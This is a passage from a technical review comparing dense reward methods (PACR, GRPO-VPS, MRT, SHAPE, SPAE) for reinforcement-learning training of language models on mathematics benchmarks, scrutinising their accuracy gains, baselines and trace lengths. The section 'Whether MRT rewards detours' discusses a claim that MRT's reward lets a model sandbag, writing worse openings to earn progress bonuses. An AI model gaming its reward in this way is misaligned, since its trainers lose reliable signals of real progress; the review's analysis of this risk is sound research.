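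The smallest model's results show how noisy AIME scores are. The model solved six AIME problems before training, four after outcome-only training with Dr. GRPO, and seven after training with Dense-PACR. But Dr. GRPO raised its score on MATH500, a set of school competition problems, from 33.0% to 76.8%, so the drop from six to four on AIME is probably chance. If so, two of the three problems that Dense-PACR gained over Dr. GRPO only make up for that drop.

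All nine AIME scores for the trained models (three methods on three models) are whole multiples of 1/30. An average over three runs can be any multiple of 1/90, so some scores would be expected to fall between multiples of 1/30. The runs may have happened to agree, or the AIME column may report a median or a single run. At least one entry elsewhere in the table must be an average, because no single run over 500 problems can score 81.9%. How the AIME scores were calculated matters only for the strength of the evidence, because a difference of three problems in one run is much weaker evidence than a mean difference of three problems over three runs.

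Rankings on one AIME exam also don't reliably carry over to the next. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares three training runs on three years of the exam. The run that used a reward model for chat led on AIME 2024, while the one trained on mathematics led on AIME 2025 and 2026.

With Dense-PACR, Qwen3-4B scored 8.2 points higher on OlympiadBench than with Dr. GRPO. That is about 55 of the 675 problems, too large a difference to attribute to a lucky run. Sparse-PACR, which gives one bonus per trace, gained almost as much. But both comparisons use the same Dr. GRPO baseline, which raised this model's MATH500 score by 48 points and its OlympiadBench score by only 7. If something unrelated to the reward held the baseline back on OlympiadBench, both versions of PACR would appear to gain. Dense-PACR changed the Qwen2.5-Math models' OlympiadBench scores by less than a point, and Qwen3-4B's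 changes on the three remaining benchmarks nearly cancel out. Rerunning the Qwen3-4B baseline would be more informative than any further analysis of the table.

### PACR's variants

Sparse-PACR averaged 42.6, 51.0 and 55.3% on the three models, beating Dr. GRPO by 0.7 to 1.4 points but trailing Dense-PACR each time. Yoon and colleagues take this as evidence that finer feedback helps. Without AIME, however, Sparse-PACR's mean gains over Dr. GRPO are −0.5, 0.0 and about +2.7 points. Dense-PACR still leads Sparse-PACR by 1.1 and 0.4 points on the Qwen2.5-Math models when AIME is excluded, but it trails by half a point on Qwen3-4B, where its higher overall average comes entirely from four AIME problems. These results therefore give only weak support for scoring individual steps rather than giving each trace one bonus.

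The other ablation compares PACR's min-max scaling, which never penalizes a step, with the conventional method, which can. The conventional method levelled off at a lower accuracy, and Yoon and colleagues attribute the difference to the penalties. But the conventional method also leaves the returns unscaled, and a single step can raise the log-probability of the answer by more than 4. With the same weight of 0.1, its dense signal would be several times stronger than PACR's. An overly strong signal could also produce fast early learning followed by a plateau, so a fair test of the penalties would first have to match the sizes of the two signals.

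With scaling, the dense term is small. If one of eight answers is correct, each wrong trace has an outcome advantage of −0.125, or −0.1125 after the weight of 0.9 is applied. The dense term adds at most 0.1, so the total for any step in a wrong trace lies between −0.1125 and −0.0125. If more answers are correct, the penalty on wrong traces grows and the dense term matters less. In a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, PACR can therefore reduce the penalty on a promising step in a wrong trace but can never turn it into a reward, whereas GRPO-VPS often rewards such steps.

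When all eight answers in a group are right or all are wrong, every outcome advantage is zero, so Dr. GRPO gets no training signal from that group, while PACR still gets one from its dense term. This difference could explain some or all of PACR's gain. DAPO's rule of sampling until every group contains both right and wrong answers is a much simpler fix.

Largely the same team later ran that comparison on models that answer questions about images. In *PDCR*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 47,000 questions and tested them on seven benchmarks, with the same settings for every method. One baseline was GRPO with DAPO's sampling rule but none of DAPO's other changes.

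| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.6 | 51.5 |
| GRPO with DAPO's sampling rule | 44.1 | 52.0 |
| PACR | 44.4 | 52.2 |

The sampling rule alone accounts for 0.5 of PACR's 0.8-point gain on the smaller model and 0.5 of its 0.7-point gain on the larger, leaving 0.3 and 0.2 points. These benchmarks have far more questions than AIME, so a few questions can't swing the averages, but gains this small could still vanish in another training run. The result may not transfer exactly to text, since this version of PACR pools the returns of all steps before scaling them, while the original compares traces step by step. It still shows that the original experiments lack an obvious baseline, the sampling rule alone.

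PACR also shortened the image models' traces compared with GRPO. Yoon and colleagues give no trace lengths for the text models, whose traces could become longer because of one detail of the original formula. PACR treats a trace's return as zero after the trace has ended, so the last steps of the longest trace are compared only with zeros, and any positive return there, however small, earns the full bonus.

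### GRPO-VPS

Wang and colleagues trained the same two Qwen2.5-Math models and Gemma-2-2B, a small general model from Google. For evaluation, they sampled at temperature 1, where the model draws each token with the probability it assigns to it, and averaged four runs. They compared GRPO-VPS with outcome-only methods and with two methods that use feedback from inside the trace. The first is GRPO with the process reward model Skywork-o1. The second is S-GRPO, which stops a trace early at several points, checks the answer at each, and gives a larger reward for correct answers that come sooner.

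| Model and method | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | MATH | OlympiadBench | Average | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B: GRPO | 46.9 | 18.3 | 68.8 | 30.0 | 41.0 | 3,772 |
| 1.5B: Dr. GRPO | 44.4 | 20.0 | 70.5 | 30.8 | 41.4 | 3,756 |
| 1.5B: process reward model | 50.0 | 11.7 | 71.4 | 29.8 | 40.7 | 3,607 |
| 1.5B: S-GRPO | 46.3 | 14.2 | 67.5 | 28.3 | 39.1 | 3,523 |
| 1.5B: GRPO-VPS | 55.0 | 15.0 | 72.2 | 32.1 | 43.6 | 3,355 |
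| 7B: GRPO | 62.5 | 30.0 | 75.4 | 36.8 | 51.2 | 3,620 |
| 7B: Dr. GRPO | 64.4 | 28.3 | 75.5 | 35.9 | 51.0 | 3,534 |
| 7B: process reward model | 63.8 | 30.0 | 75.6 | 38.8 | 52.0 | 3,791 |
| 7B: S-GRPO | 61.9 | 25.8 | 74.9 | 35.8 | 49.6 | 3,136 |
| 7B: GRPO-VPS | 64.8 | 31.7 | 75.6 | 37.2 | 52.3 | 3,121 |
| Gemma-2-2B: GRPO | 7.5 | 0.0 | 31.0 | 5.9 | 11.1 | 3,115 |
| Gemma-2-2B: GRPO-VPS | 8.1 | 0.8 | 31.6 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 2,399 |

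At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO-VPS beats GRPO by 2.6 points on average, but 2.0 of those points come from AMC, which has only about 40 problems. On AIME, GRPO-VPS scores 15.0%, compared with 18.3% for GRPO. Over four evaluation runs, that is 18 correct answers out of 120 instead of 22, or a difference of one problem per run. This is weak evidence of harm, just as PACR's extra AIME problems are weak evidence of benefit. The results on MATH and OlympiadBench are firmer evidence. GRPO-VPS beats GRPO by 3.4 points on MATH and 2.1 on OlympiadBench, and it beats Dr. GRPO, the closer control, by 1.7 and 1.3 points.

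The scores of the three outcome-only methods at this size also differ by as much as the gain from GRPO-VPS. GSPO, another outcome-only variant of GRPO, averaged 38.8%, 2.6 points below Dr. GRPO.

At 7 billion parameters, the advantage on the larger tests mostly disappears. GRPO-VPS gains 0.2 points over GRPO on MATH and 0.4 on OlympiadBench, so the rise in its average score from 51.2 to 52.3% comes mainly from AMC and AIME. PACR shows the same pattern. At this model size, each method scores 0.1 points above the Dr. GRPO baseline in its own study on MATH problems.

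The process reward model does about as well as GRPO-VPS at 7 billion parameters, with an average of 52.0%. It ties on MATH and leads by 1.6 points on OlympiadBench, but GRPO-VPS needs no second model and its traces are 18% shorter. Wang and colleagues also tested Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, a public model that other researchers had trained with a different kind of process reward. It scored only 15.0% on AIME, and they infer that such rewards generalize poorly. Its OlympiadBench score suggests otherwise. At 42.2%, it is five points above GRPO-VPS, on a test more than twenty times as large as AIME. Eurus was also trained with a different pipeline, so neither score isolates the effect of the reward.

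On Gemma, accuracy rises by 0.6 points from a very low base. The AIME score of 0.8% is one correct answer in 120.

### Shorter traces and the length limit

The reduction in length is more consistent than the gain in accuracy. GRPO-VPS used 11% fewer tokens than GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 14% fewer on the 7-billion one and 23% fewer on Gemma, and its traces were shorter on every benchmark. It also used 11% and 12% fewer tokens on the Qwen models than Dr. GRPO, which removes GRPO's bias towards long wrong answers. S-GRPO's traces were about as short on the 7-billion-parameter model, but its accuracy was 1.6 points lower than GRPO's.

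The GRPO-VPS formula has no length term. A plausible reason for the effect is that the differences in confidence always add up to the total rise over the trace, so padding a trace with extra segments lowers the average bonus per segment. At the method's weight of 1.2, a correct trace that raises confidence from 0.05 to 1.00 earns an average bonus of 0.285 per segment if it has four segments and 0.114 if it has ten.

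GRPO-VPS produced shorter answers than GRPO, but not always shorter than the untrained model's. The untrained Qwen models wrote long, repetitive answers, and every kind of training shortened them. Gemma's answers averaged 391 tokens before training, 3,115 after GRPO and 2,399 after GRPO-VPS, so with the dense reward they grew less but were still about six times as long as before training.

Wang and colleagues give a maximum of 3,072 tokens for both training and evaluation, but most of their average token counts outside MATH are higher, up to 5,731 for a trained model and 5,782 for an untrained one. The evaluation may have allowed longer answers than the paper states, or the counts may include text beyond the cutoff.

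The accuracy results should be read differently under the two explanations. If the evaluation allowed longer answers, the models often wrote past the point at which training cut them off, and their output there partly reflects habits that were never tested in training. If scoring stopped at 3,072 tokens, any later answer counted as wrong. A method that shortens traces would then gain accuracy because more answers arrive before the limit, so the shorter traces and higher accuracy would partly be the same benefit. Scoring all the models again with a much higher limit would show how much of the gain comes from better reasoning.

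Sampling at temperature 1 adds another uncertainty. It generally lowers scores. Dr. GRPO at 7 billion parameters scored 75.5% on MATH here, compared with 81.8% on MATH500 with greedy decoding in the PACR experiments. It also favours models that concentrate their probability on fewer continuations, because they sample unlikely bad tokens less often. Wang and colleagues observed such a concentration when they trained with GRPO-VPS on subjects outside mathematics. If the same happened here, some of the gain would disappear under greedy decoding.

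### Training on confidence alone

Wang and colleagues also trained with each part of the reward separately and measured accuracy on MATH:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome and confidence | 72.0 |
| Outcome only | 68.8 |
| Confidence only | 50.1 |

The outcome-only figure equals GRPO's MATH score on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the ablation presumably used that model, which scored 22.6% before training. Training on the confidence reward alone more than doubled its accuracy, but produced only about 60% of the improvement that the outcome reward alone did.

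If the measure of confidence were perfect, training on its differences should work at least as well as training on outcomes. The gap suggests that forced answers are a poor proxy for the model's true chance of finishing correctly.

Suppose a model solves a question 25% of the time when it reasons in full, but only 5% of the time when it must answer at once. With an accurate measure, a correct trace would gain 0.75 and a wrong one would lose 0.25. These cancel on average, because correct traces are a third as common as wrong ones. With forced answers, a correct trace gains 0.95 and a wrong one loses only 0.05. The average is now +0.20, so training on average reinforces whatever the model writes and barely penalizes wrong traces. Adding the outcome advantage restores the penalty, because each segment of a wrong trace then starts from −0.25.

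Rewarding confidence alone also does not directly train the model to finish. The trainer supplies the correct answer when it measures confidence, so a trace that never states an answer can still receive the full reward, even though it would be scored as wrong in an evaluation.

Unlike the confidence differences, the outcome reward thus properly penalizes failure and gives the model a reason to state the answer. The 3.2-point gain from combining the two signals shows that confidence can improve on outcome-only training for a small model. All the other weights Wang and colleagues tried, from 0.2 to 1.6, also beat 68.8%. The gain does not support using confidence where the final answer cannot be checked automatically, and measuring confidence requires the correct answer anyway.

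Poor measurement may not be the whole explanation, because a heavily weighted dense reward can lower accuracy even when the measure is better. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated the true chance of a correct answer directly by cutting each solution at several points, letting the model continue from each cut and counting how many continuations ended correctly. When they kept the outcome reward but gave this dense signal a high weight, accuracy ended 12.4 points below outcome-only training. A separate estimate indicated that the updates still pointed towards higher accuracy, but the model's outputs became much more random and moved far from those of the starting model. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with over-optimizing the dense reward. Something similar could have happened in the confidence-only run.

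Wang and colleagues checked their signal directly against human judgement. They took 600 solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled individual reasoning steps as good, neutral or bad, and dropped the neutral steps. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 74% of the steps flagged as good by a rise in confidence were labelled good, and 77% of all good steps were flagged, giving a combined score (F1) of 0.757. These figures are hard to interpret without the share of good steps in the sample, because a rule that called every step good would reach the same F1 if 61% of the steps were good. The 7-billion-parameter model did no better than the smaller one, while a 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.803.

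Splitting each response according to the number of uncertain tokens gave faster learning and higher accuracy on MATH than splitting it into six equal parts.

### Independent checks

As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a rerun of PACR or GRPO-VPS on these benchmarks. The nearest outside evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, who trained a similar model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the same source. The model's solutions were even shorter, at most 380 tokens in the main experiments. Singh and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study and used up to 24 paired training runs, compared with three in the PACR experiments.

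Their reward for a segment, like that of GRPO-VPS, is the change in estimated success from the segment's start to its end, but they estimate success from full continuations. After the same number of updates (about 50), training with this reward scored 1.5 points higher than outcome-only GRPO (95% interval 1.0 to 2.1). This is close to the gains of GRPO-VPS over Dr. GRPO on the larger tests at this model size. In a second setup with a higher learning rate and greedy decoding, a low weight on the dense reward gave results equivalent to outcome-only training within a margin of 3 points. That margin does not rule out average gains like those of PACR and GRPO-VPS, which were at most 3.0 points. In a sweep of 43 runs on Qwen2.5-7B, no dense setting improved on the average gain of outcome-only training, which is consistent with the small differences on MATH at that size.

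The continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens, and the early lead became a deficit once Singh and colleagues gave both methods the same compute. PACR and GRPO-VPS avoid this extra generation because they only score the known answer at each cut. Another variant in the same study also generates no extra text. It predicts the chance of success from the model's internal activity and credits each segment with the change in the prediction. With equal numbers of generated tokens, it finished 0.4 points below outcome-only GRPO over 24 runs, with an interval from −1.2 to +0.3. This counts against the idea that low-compute step-by-step credit helps regardless of its source. It does not rule out a gain for forced answers, because the predictor has no access to the correct answer to the question at hand, while PACR and GRPO-VPS use it at every cut.

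## Comparisons on models that already write long reasoning

Many reinforcement-learning projects start from a model that already reasons at length. DeepSeek trained its R1 model to write traces of many thousands of tokens, with false starts and repeated checks, and then taught smaller Qwen and Llama models to imitate them. Qu and colleagues tested MRT on these "R1-Distill" models, as did Ai and colleagues with SHAPE and Wu and colleagues with SPAE. Each group also used at least one other long-reasoning model.

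Models that already write long reasoning have gained much of the benefit of training on mathematics, so another round usually adds only a few points of accuracy, whatever the reward. The length of their answers can change more, because an answer to an AIME problem often exceeds 10,000 tokens and the model may have found the right result long before it stops.

### MRT's own results

Qu and colleagues ran the reinforcement-learning version of MRT on two models with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained the first, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 4,000 problems from NuminaMath, a large public collection. The second, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, is the first model after another team had given it a long round of outcome-only training. Qu and colleagues trained it further on 919 AIME problems from 1989 to 2023. The baseline was plain GRPO on the same problems. For evaluation, they sampled 20 answers per problem,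 with a limit of about 16,000 tokens.

| Starting model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | Minerva Math | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before training | 28.7 | 26.0 | 69.9 | 19.8 | 80.1 | 44.9 |
| with GRPO | 29.8 | 27.3 | 70.5 | 22.1 | 80.3 | 46.0 |
| with MRT | 30.3 | 29.3 | 72.9 | 22.5 | 80.4 | 47.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, before training | 42.8 | 36.7 | 83.0 | 24.6 | 85.2 | 54.5 |
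| with GRPO | 44.5 | 39.3 | 81.5 | 24.7 | 84.9 | 55.0 |
| with GRPO and a length penalty | 40.3 | 30.3 | 77.3 | 23.0 | 83.2 | 50.8 |
| with MRT | 47.2 | 39.7 | 83.1 | 24.2 | 85.1 | 55.9 |

Qu and colleagues summarize this as an improvement two to three times as large as that from outcome-only training. The ratio is correct, but both improvements are small. MRT gains 1.1 points over GRPO on the first model and 0.9 on the second. The two methods differ by at most half a point on Minerva Math and MATH500, which together have 772 problems. The gains come from the much smaller AIME and AMC sets.

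The Carnegie Mellon group behind MRT later repeated the experiment with new training code. CMU-AIRe's *MRT-offline*, a model released publicly with its scores, started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and averaged 46.2% over 64 answers per problem, compared with 45.4% for GRPO and 45.0% for the starting model. MRT's improvement was again about two and a half times GRPO's, but its lead over GRPO was only 0.7 points, and 0.6 of those points came from AMC. On Minerva Math, MRT scored 1.5 points below GRPO.

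Qu and colleagues report that MRT is about 1.5 times as token-efficient as GRPO, measured by how many tokens a majority vote over several answers needs to reach a given accuracy. Each additional vote helps less than the one before, so a slightly more accurate model can reach the same accuracy with far fewer votes. The result does not mean that MRT's individual answers were a third shorter. During training on the AIME problems, answers averaged around 5,000 tokens with both methods, and MRT reduced length only "slightly".

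Qu and colleagues also cut reasoning traces off at increasing token budgets, forced an answer at each cutoff, and averaged the gap between accuracy and 100% across the budgets. MRT had the smallest average gap. This may be partly because half of the completions in MRT's training groups are forced answers. When they extended the models' reasoning beyond the training budget by appending words such as "Wait", MRT kept its lead on DeepScaleR but gained no more from the extra reasoning than the other methods.

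### A rerun by other authors

Ai and colleagues at Huawei trained their own version of MRT as a baseline for SHAPE. They used three starting models and the same training problems for every method. They cut responses off at 8,192 tokens when training the two 1.5-billion-parameter models and at 16,384 when training Qwen3-4B, but allowed 32,768 in evaluation. They sampled about 1,000 answers per benchmark, or 32 per AIME problem and two per MATH500 problem. The table gives average accuracy over the five benchmarks and then average tokens per answer.

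| Starting model | GRPO | MRT, as rerun | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 | 51.9%, 4,632 | 54.7%, 4,165 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.6%, 5,416 | 57.1%, 4,238 | 59.4%, 3,765 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 | 74.2%, 8,295 | 77.5%, 7,404 |

The rerun supports the finding that MRT produces shorter traces than GRPO. Its traces were 24%, 22% and 14% shorter on the three models, and shorter on every benchmark for each, a larger reduction than Qu and colleagues found. MRT's accuracy was 1.5 points higher than GRPO's on DeepScaleR but 0.2 points lower on the other two models, so the rerun does not show a general gain in accuracy.

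Neither finding applies directly to the published method, because Ai and colleagues changed how traces are generated and rewarded. In the original, the model continues a trace that an earlier checkpoint began and receives one progress bonus for the whole continuation. In the rerun, the current model writes the entire trace and receives a separate bonus for each segment. In a correct trace, the advantage is 1.3 for a segment that starts from a confidence of zero and 1.0 for one that re-checks a settled answer. This could explain why the rerun shortened traces more than the original did.

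The Carnegie Mellon group tried a similar design in CMU-AIRe's *MRT-online*, which rewards every episode of a trace that the current model writes from the start. It led GRPO by only 0.1 points, compared with 0.7 for the single bonus. The group suspects noise is the reason, because it sampled only four forced answers at each cut. Two teams have now found almost no accuracy gain from per-segment versions of MRT on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. So far, only the group that designed the published version has provided evidence that it improves accuracy.

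### SHAPE's gains over GRPO

SHAPE beat GRPO by 2.6, 3.8 and 3.1 points on the three models and used 32%, 31% and 23% fewer tokens. Its accuracy was higher in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. SHAPE's gains do not depend on AIME, unlike most of PACR's gains on the Qwen2.5-Math models. Without the two AIME sets, SHAPE's mean gains are 2.2, 2.4 and 4.0 points. The largest gain on the three remaining benchmarks is 6.2 points, on Minerva Math with Qwen3-4B, or about 17 of the 272 problems.

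These are the largest consistent gains over outcome-only training on long-reasoning models, but the GRPO baseline may be weak. Ai and colleagues don't report the models' scores before training. Qu and colleagues measured DeepScaleR without further training at 42.8% on AIME 2024 and 36.7% on AIME 2025. Ai and colleagues measured it at 38.6% and 35.7% after GRPO training, even though they allowed answers twice as long. This comparison is rough because the two evaluations also differ in other ways. But if GRPO made DeepScaleR worse, part of SHAPE's 7.0-point lead on AIME 2024 comes from avoiding that damage, and SHAPE's 45.6% is only 2.8 points above the score Qu and colleagues measured without further training.

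Outcome-only training also seems to have helped Qwen3-4B very little on the two AIME exams. Wu and colleagues measured the untrained model at 71.0% and 64.0%. In the SHAPE experiments, it scored 71.3% and 65.8% after GRPO training.

Some of GRPO's answers also never finished. Ai and colleagues plotted answer lengths and found a spike near the 32,768-token limit for GRPO on the harder benchmarks. They interpreted the spike as the model getting stuck in loops or producing incoherent text. MRT had smaller spikes, and SHAPE had almost none.

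A few runaway answers can greatly increase the average answer length. On AIME 2025, SHAPE averaged 5,425 tokens per answer and GRPO averaged 8,109, a difference of 2,684. Replacing one runaway answer with a typical SHAPE answer saves about 27,000 tokens, so a runaway rate of one in ten would account for the whole difference. The published results don't include the actual rate. Runaways are unlikely to explain all of the difference, because SHAPE's answers were also shorter at every level of difficulty in a separate sample of 100 problems. Still, runaway answers are almost always wrong, so a method that prevents loops improves accuracy and saves tokens without necessarily improving any step of the reasoning.

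### SHAPE's ablations

Ai and colleagues tested variants of SHAPE with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the two AIME exams. The most informative variant fixes the discount at 0.9 for every segment, so it no longer discounts long segments more heavily than short ones.

| Method | Tokens, AIME 2024 | Tokens, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8,772 | 8,109 |
| SHAPE with a fixed discount | 6,955 | 6,610 |
| SHAPE | 6,164 | 5,425 |
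| SHAPE with the discount falling as low as 0.7 | 4,580 | 3,920 |

With the fixed discount, SHAPE's traces are still 21% shorter than GRPO's on AIME 2024 and 18% shorter on AIME 2025. About 70% and 56% of its saving therefore remains without the length-dependent part of the discount. The rerun of MRT, which has no length term, used 6,577 and 6,085 tokens. Most of the shortening thus seems to come from how these methods distribute credit within a trace, or from whatever made GRPO's answers so long.

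Letting the discount fall to 0.7 made traces much shorter, but accuracy collapsed. Ai and colleagues conclude that the model cut its reasoning short to avoid the length penalty. With a discount of 0.7, a long segment that raises confidence from 5/8 to 7/8 scores 0.7 × 0.875 − 0.625, or about −0.01, so the method slightly penalizes substantial progress.

The other components mattered less. Cutting the trace at fixed markers instead of at uncertain tokens lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 0.3 points. Removing the extra weight on uncertain tokens also lowered accuracy and made traces 1% to 3% shorter. In another test, accuracy rose as the number of segments increased from one to eight and then levelled off. This test is better evidence for dense measurement than the comparison with GRPO, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

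SHAPE applies a larger penalty to segments that start from high confidence, on the theory that progress from low confidence is worth more. To test this, Ai and colleagues related the change in confidence over each of about 410,000 training segments to the final result. For segments that started at 0.25 or below, each unit of confidence gained was associated with a rise of 0.65 in the success rate, compared with 0.55 for segments that started at 0.5 or above. However, they excluded segments that fell from 0.25 to zero from the low group and applied no similar filter to the high group. A success rate can't go below zero, so the excluded segments would probably have flattened the low group's slope, and the filter may explain some of the difference between 0.65 and 0.55.

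### Whether MRT rewards detours

Ai and colleagues object that MRT encourages "sandbagging". Qu and colleagues appear to have published no direct reply, but their method largely avoids the problem. An earlier checkpoint writes the opening of each trace and training applies only to the continuations, so the trained model cannot increase its bonus by writing a worse opening.

The objection is also hard to reconcile with other parts of the SHAPE paper. The paper states that MRT's intermediate potentials cancel when summed over a trace, which would mean that a fall and the later recovery earn nothing. The potentials do not cancel under the formula the paper gives for MRT, but a model that exploited this would be expected to write longer traces, and the MRT traces in the same experiments were 14% to 24% shorter than GRPO's.

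The direct evidence is how often confidence fell during training. Falls became steadily less frequent under SHAPE, but SHAPE penalizes every fall, so its reward should produce that trend whether or not MRT has a flaw. Under MRT, falls became more frequent late in training. This could mean deliberate detours, but it could equally be ordinary fluctuation in a quantity that MRT's reward does not control.

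### SPAE's results

Wu and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-4B on the DAPO project's problems for 560 to 640 steps. They capped responses at 16,384 tokens in training and 32,768 in evaluation. They also reran two outcome-only methods, DAPO and REINFORCE++ with baseline, on each model. These are stronger baselines than the plain GRPO used in the MRT and SHAPE experiments. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, with 16 answers per problem.

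| Starting model | Before training | DAPO | REINFORCE++ | SPAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.10%, 9,023 | 62.73%, 8,213 | 62.41%, 7,964 | 63.86%, 6,825 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.86%, 9,671 | 60.14%, 9,799 | 59.45%, 9,133 | 60.21%, 8,019 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.32%, 10,903 | 70.02%, 7,746 | 69.40%, 7,849 | 70.77%, 7,250 |

SPAE scored 1.1, 0.1 and 0.8 points higher than DAPO, with traces that were 17%, 18% and 6% shorter. About two thirds of the gain on the 7-billion-parameter model came from the two AIME exams. Its gains on the three largest tests, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and GPQA, were 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4 points. On Llama, SPAE shortened traces but did not noticeably improve accuracy.

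The paper's headline figures, all for the 7-billion-parameter model, are larger than the gains over DAPO because they compare SPAE with the model before training. On AIME 2025, for example, SPAE scores 3.3 points higher than the model before training and uses 25% fewer tokens, but compared with DAPO the differences are 1.3 points and 16%. Wu and colleagues quote a 24.4% reduction in length for GPQA, but the figures in their results table give 20%. The 24.4% is the reduction in average length over all six benchmarks.

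On the other two models, most of the change since the start of training came from the outcome reward. DAPO, which uses no dense reward, raised Llama's accuracy by 6.28 points, compared with 6.35 for SPAE. It shortened Qwen3-4B's average answer by 29%, compared with 34% for SPAE.

Even DAPO may not have improved the 7-billion-parameter model as much as reinforcement learning can. The RLinf training library's documentation, *GRPO training for Math Reasoning*, lists five other models of this size trained with reinforcement learning that score between 61.7% and 68.6% on AIME 2024. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, DAPO scored 56.3% and SPAE scored 59.4%.

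SPAE does not clearly widen the range of problems a model can solve. Its average pass@16 over the six benchmarks (the chance that at least one of 16 answers is correct) differs from that of REINFORCE++ by +0.3, +0.5 and −0.4 points on the three models. On Qwen3-4B, every trained version has a lower average pass@16 than the untrained model. SPAE's gains in pass@1 therefore come mainly from solving the same problems more reliably.

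### SPAE's ablations

Wu and colleagues removed SPAE's two main parts in turn on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. One part rewards changes in potential. The other, which they call the saturation penalty, reduces outcome credit after the potential has exceeded 0.9. REINFORCE++ is the closest outcome-only control because SPAE uses its normalization.

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | 62.41 | 7,964 |
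| SPAE | 63.86 | 6,825 |
| SPAE without the saturation penalty | 63.98 | 7,517 |
| SPAE without the reward for changes in potential | 62.47 | 6,773 |
| SPAE without certainty in the potential | 62.43 | 6,967 |

Removing the saturation penalty hardly changes accuracy but lengthens traces by 692 tokens. Removing the reward for changes in potential keeps traces short but lowers accuracy to the level of REINFORCE++. The penalty alone therefore shortens traces by 15% without lowering accuracy, while the reward for changes adds 1.6 points of accuracy and shortens traces by 6%. Three quarters of those 1.6 points come from the two AIME exams, and the gain shrank or vanished when Wu and colleagues gave this reward a smaller or larger weight.

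In the last row, which leaves out certainty, the potential depends only on confidence in the correct answer. This version is the closest to PACR and GRPO-VPS, and its accuracy is the same as that of REINFORCE++. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the potential needs both measures. But dropping certainty also changes the scale of the potential and the point at which it passes 0.9, and they report no retuning. Rewarding only confidence in the correct answer may not be enough on long-reasoning models, but a single run can't establish this.

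### Over-checking and right-to-wrong failures

Wu and colleagues designed the saturation penalty to stop what they call over-checking, where a model keeps verifying its solution after solving the problem. They count tokens before the potential first exceeds 0.9 as solving and all later tokens as checking. Sometimes the model abandons the right answer while checking. They count a wrong trace as a right-to-wrong failure if its potential exceeded 0.9 at any point. The table covers R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on both AIME exams. Its token counts are for correct traces only, and its failure rates are the share of wrong traces that are right-to-wrong failures.

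| Method | Accuracy | Solving tokens | Checking tokens | Right-to-wrong failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.0 | 4,354 | 1,511 | 8.1% |
| DAPO | 48.9 | 4,581 | 1,787 | 9.5% |
| REINFORCE++ | 48.7 | 4,414 | 1,313 | 6.3% |
| SPAE | 51.1 | 3,483 | 614 | 2.7% |

SPAE cut the tokens spent on checking by more than half compared with either outcome-only method. It also cut the tokens spent on solving by 21% compared with REINFORCE++, although Wu and colleagues describe the solving effort as intact. The reduction in solving accounts for more than half of the tokens saved on correct traces.

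Having fewer right-to-wrong failures could explain much of SPAE's accuracy gain on these exams. These failures make up 3.2% of all traces with REINFORCE++ and 1.3% with SPAE, a difference of 1.9 points, while SPAE's lead in accuracy is 2.4 points. The ablation contradicts the idea that the saturation penalty raises accuracy by preventing these failures, because SPAE scored slightly higher on both AIME exams without the penalty. The reward for changes in potential may prevent them instead, since it penalizes a step that abandons the right answer. Failure rates for the two ablated versions would show which part is responsible.

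Another difficulty is that Wu and colleagues use the potential both to train models with SPAE and to detect these failures. They checked it with a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, which read correct traces and marked the sentence where the right answer was first established. The potential first exceeded 0.9 at exactly that step in 86% of traces, earlier in 10.5% and later in 3.5%. This is good evidence for the division into solving and checking, but weaker evidence about right-to-wrong failures, because those occur in wrong traces, where a forced answer may be correct only by luck.

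In another experiment, Wu and colleagues stopped the untrained model as soon as the potential exceeded 0.9 and had it write its final answer. Accuracy rose from 46.0% to 48.4%, and the average answer shrank from 13,765 tokens to 12,931. Nobody could use this rule in practice, because computing the potential requires the correct answer. But the result shows that too much checking does some harm and wastes an estimated 6% of tokens.

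### What shortens the traces

On the two AIME exams, SPAE's answers averaged about 10,300 tokens, some 3,470 fewer than the untrained model's. Over-checking can't explain most of this reduction, because stopping the untrained model at the right moment shortened its answers by only 834 tokens. DAPO, which does not measure confidence, shortened answers by about 1,780 tokens.

The remaining difference between SPAE and the outcome-only methods is mostly in correct traces, which averaged 6,368 tokens with DAPO, 5,727 with REINFORCE++ and 4,097 with SPAE. Together with the overall averages and accuracies, these figures imply that wrong answers averaged roughly 17,000 tokens with all three methods. SPAE thus shortens the model's reasoning mainly on problems it can solve. This fits the design of the saturation penalty, which takes effect only after the model has found the right answer.

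The token limit in training also shortens traces, even without a special reward. In *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained DeepScaleR using plain GRPO with a reward based only on correctness and a limit of 4,000 tokens. The average answer fell by 26%, from 5,118 tokens to 3,775, and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 52.4% to 53.6%.

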